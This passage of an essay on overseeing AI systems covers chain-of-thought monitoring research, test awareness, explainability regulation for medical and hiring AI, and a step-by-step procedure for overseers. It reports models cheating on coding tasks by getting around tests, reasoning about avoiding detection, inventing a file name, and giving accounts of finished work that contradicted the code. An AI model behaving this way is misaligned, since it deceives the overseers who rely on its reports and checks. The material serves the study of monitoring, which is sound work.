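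Test awareness also seems to vary between settings. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders found signs of it on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark but in under 1% of real conversations. These tools can also reveal other concerns that a model does not write down. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a model that cheated on a training task while descriptions of its activations referred to avoiding detection. As in the auditing games, the tool helped to find something hidden, which it can do even if it does not improve predictions, as in the CHIVE test.

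### Detecting misconduct in a transcript

Karvonen and colleagues investigated a case in which a model needed a file name to use a tool, had none, and invented one. An overseer can detect this by comparing the name with the rest of the transcript, but has to know the cause to predict when it will happen again. The cause was an instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

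Written reasoning can make misbehavior much easier to detect, because a model may state a plan that its actions only hint at. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) measured this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger agent that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by getting around the tests of its code. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, compared with 60% when it saw everything except the reasoning.

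Suppose 500 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and each version of the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, or 475 transcripts. The version with the reasoning catches 475 of the 500 cheating transcripts, while the version without it catches 300. Even with the reasoning, half of the flags are false, so someone still has to check them.

The share of cheating caught is an incomplete measure, because a monitor that flagged every transcript would score 100%. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used a score that accounts for false alarms:

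score = (share of misconduct flagged) × (share of honest cases not flagged)

A monitor scores zero if it flags everything or nothing. Across a broad set of evaluations, monitors given a model's reasoning generally did better than monitors given only its actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

These gains are in detecting misconduct, and they depend on the reasoning containing evidence of it. Although a written plan to cheat is strong evidence of cheating, not finding one is much weaker evidence that the model is honest. Karvonen and colleagues also ran their pipeline on models that reason before they answer, and found many behaviors whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning, including some where the reasoning was unfaithful.

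A model's account of its finished work can also mislead. When peralice checked attempts that an automated grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its work made the grader look mistaken. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from the ones in those descriptions. A monitor therefore has to check a model's account of its work against the work itself.

### Should regulators require explanations?

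*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. It distinguishes models that people can read directly, such as a short list of weights, from complex models that come with an explanation after the fact. A second program usually produces that explanation by finding a simple formula that roughly reproduces the complex model's outputs. The complex model still makes the decision, for reasons that may not be the ones in the formula.

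"Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care" calls what users gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding". Two nearly identical scans may receive very different explanations. An investigator tracing a mistake has only an approximation of the model to work from, or several if the system has many parts. Requiring explanations could also keep accurate models off the market because no simple formula describes them well.

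Babic and colleagues suggest that regulators rely more on clinical trials that measure how a device performs in the hands of its intended users. Doctors already prescribe approved drugs without knowing the details of the trials behind them. The researchers also suggest letting users change the inputs to see how the output changes, much as an overseer might edit a résumé. They make an exception for decisions about scarce resources, such as who gets a dialysis machine. For these, they would accept a less accurate model if people could read its rules in advance.

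Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that good outcomes are themselves a reason to want explanations, because people who use an accurate AI system don't necessarily make good decisions. The paper responds to critics of explanation requirements, who usually argue that good outcomes matter more than reasons. In one study the paper describes, people used a system that was right 86% of the time to help them judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their accuracy was 55.5% without the system and 53.9% with it. They answered first on their own, and when the system disagreed, they kept their answer 72% of the time.

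People can also rely on a system too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates and did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one. The recruiters with the more accurate system spent less time and effort. Buijsman argues that good explanations would make output easier to check and would also help people correct mistakes later. For example, an applicant can only dispute the reasoning behind a decision if they know what it was.

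Buijsman concedes that common explanation methods have improved decisions little or not at all, and that people who see the explanations are no better at predicting a system's output. Buijsman takes this as evidence that the methods don't yet make AI systems understandable, not that understanding doesn't help. This interpretation defends explanations in principle but weakens the case for requiring the ones now available. In a few studies, people overrelied on AI less and performed better when explanations were designed to make answers easier to check.

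The study of recruiters supports part of each position. Testing the AI systems alone would have favored the more accurate one, while a trial with real users, as Babic and colleagues propose, showed that recruiters put in less effort. But a rejected applicant can't learn from a trial why the company turned them down, so Buijsman has the stronger argument about contesting decisions.

Buijsman also doesn't want companies to wait for better explanations. The paper's central requirement is that someone can explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the AI system. At one health insurer, for example, an AI system approves claims that score above a threshold. An employee evaluates the rest without the system's help, so a person can explain every rejection.

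A company could let its hiring model invite the strongest applicants and leave the rest to recruiters. This would work less well than it does for insurance, because interview places are limited. An applicant might miss an interview because the model had already given a place to someone else for speaking Spanish, and the recruiter could not explain that part of the decision.

### A procedure for overseers

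When an overseer can rerun a model cheaply, testing is usually better than interpreting an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues spent roughly $1 to $2 on each complete investigation of an odd behavior, and a cheaper investigating model cut the cost by more than 90%. But a company with 100,000 applicants a year can't test every possible edit to every résumé, so it has to choose. The evidence on human judgment suggests this procedure for choosing:

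1. Record how often the behavior occurred in similar past cases.
2. Make a prediction before reading the explanation, and write it down.
3. Answer a fixed set of questions about the explanation.
4. Combine the answers with the first prediction, using a rule fitted to past outcomes.
5. Override the rule only for reasons on a list written in advance.
6. Log every override and score it against what happened.

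Some of these steps have decades of evidence behind them, but the procedure as a whole is untested on AI systems.

Suppose the hiring model rejects an applicant for a sales job, and the overseer must decide whether to test adding fluent Spanish to the résumé. A test means running both versions of the résumé 30 times to see whether the model's usual answer changes. The company has already tested 1,000 similar edits, and 80 changed the answer, so the base rate is 8%. It can test only 100 of the next 1,000 edits.

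Meehl and Rosen's mathematics and the baseball experiment strongly support starting from the base rate. The study of questions about photographs provides some support for doing this with AI systems. But the base rate has to come from cases similar to the one being predicted.

Next, the overseer reads the résumé, the job description and the decision, but not the explanation. The job involves clients in Mexico, so the overseer estimates a 15% chance that Spanish would change the answer. Writing down the estimate now prevents irrelevant details in the explanation from diluting it. The evidence for this step is mixed, because people who commit to an answer may cling to it, as they did with the hotel reviews. The procedure reduces that risk by using the estimate only as an input to the rule. No one has tested whether this order improves predictions about AI systems.

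The model's explanation is that the decision was close and that the applicant has a good sales record but isn't the best fit for the team. The overseer answers three questions, with one point for each yes:

- Does the explanation describe the decision as close?
- Does it rely on a vague quality, such as "fit"?
- Does it mention the detail that the edit would change?

The score is 2. The models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested usually didn't mention the attributes that had changed their decisions, so an overseer who read the explanation without these questions might be wrong to conclude that Spanish doesn't matter just because the model never mentions it.

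Fixed questions might help because, in Einhorn's study, the features that doctors recorded were more useful than their overall ratings. But in the CHIVE test, the clues that a judge model scored added almost nothing to the transcript, so the company should expect to drop some of its questions.

For the fourth step, the company groups its 1,000 past edits by the overseer's first estimate and the explanation's score.

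| First estimate | Explanation score | Edits tested | Answer changed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0 or 1 | 560 | 17 | 3% |
| Under 10% | 2 or 3 | 140 | 7 | 5% |
| 10% or more | 0 or 1 | 200 | 26 | 13% |
| 10% or more | 2 or 3 | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The applicant's case belongs in the last row, so the final prediction is 30%.

The table also shows how much the explanations add. If the company chose 100 edits at random, it would expect to find 8 that changed the answer. It would expect to find about 19 if it chose 100 at random from those with a first estimate of 10% or more, and 30 if it chose the group in the last row. Adding the explanation score to the first estimate raises the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.75. The company would have to confirm these results on new edits, because a table fits the cases it came from better than it will fit others.

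Combining evidence by rule has more support than any other step. That support comes from the studies Grove and Meehl summarized, but none of them tested predictions of AI behavior. The closest evidence on AI comes from the study of questions about photographs, where programs learned to predict failures, but those programs did not use people's scores of explanations.

The overseer may feel that 30% is too high because the applicant also lacks management experience, but that reason isn't on the list, so the overseer still follows the rule. The list contains only facts that, like a broken leg, would nearly decide the outcome on their own. One example is a confirmed software filter that rejects the résumé whatever the model answers. The support for this step is mainly argument, because Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested it. Having to justify their work can make people use irrelevant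 details, so a manager who reviews the overseer's work should ask about the answers to the fixed questions rather than an overall impression.

The company runs the test and finds that adding Spanish changes the model's usual answer. One result is weak evidence about the rule, but the company adds it to the table.

The company should record overrides separately, with the reason for each. Suppose the overseer makes 60 overrides in a year. Twenty cite a software filter, and 19 of those are right. The other 40 cite a recent update to the model, and only 14 of those are right. Overall, 33 of the 60 are right, which looks like a small benefit from letting the overseer intervene. The figures for each reason show that the company should keep allowing overrides that cite the filter and stop allowing those that cite an update.

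If an override cancels a test, no one can learn whether the override was right, just as Pennsylvania's parole board could not learn whether it was right about the prisoners it did not release. The company should test every overridden case anyway, along with a random sample of the edits that the rule would skip. The random sample would also show whether the base rate had changed.

Given Karelaia and Hogarth's findings on feedback, the log is more likely to help people correct the rule and the list of reasons than to make the overseer's judgments more accurate.

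The procedure also requires data on past outcomes, and a company that wants to give an AI agent access to its bank account has no record of earlier thefts. The company can monitor the agent's reasoning and actions and limit how much money the agent can move.
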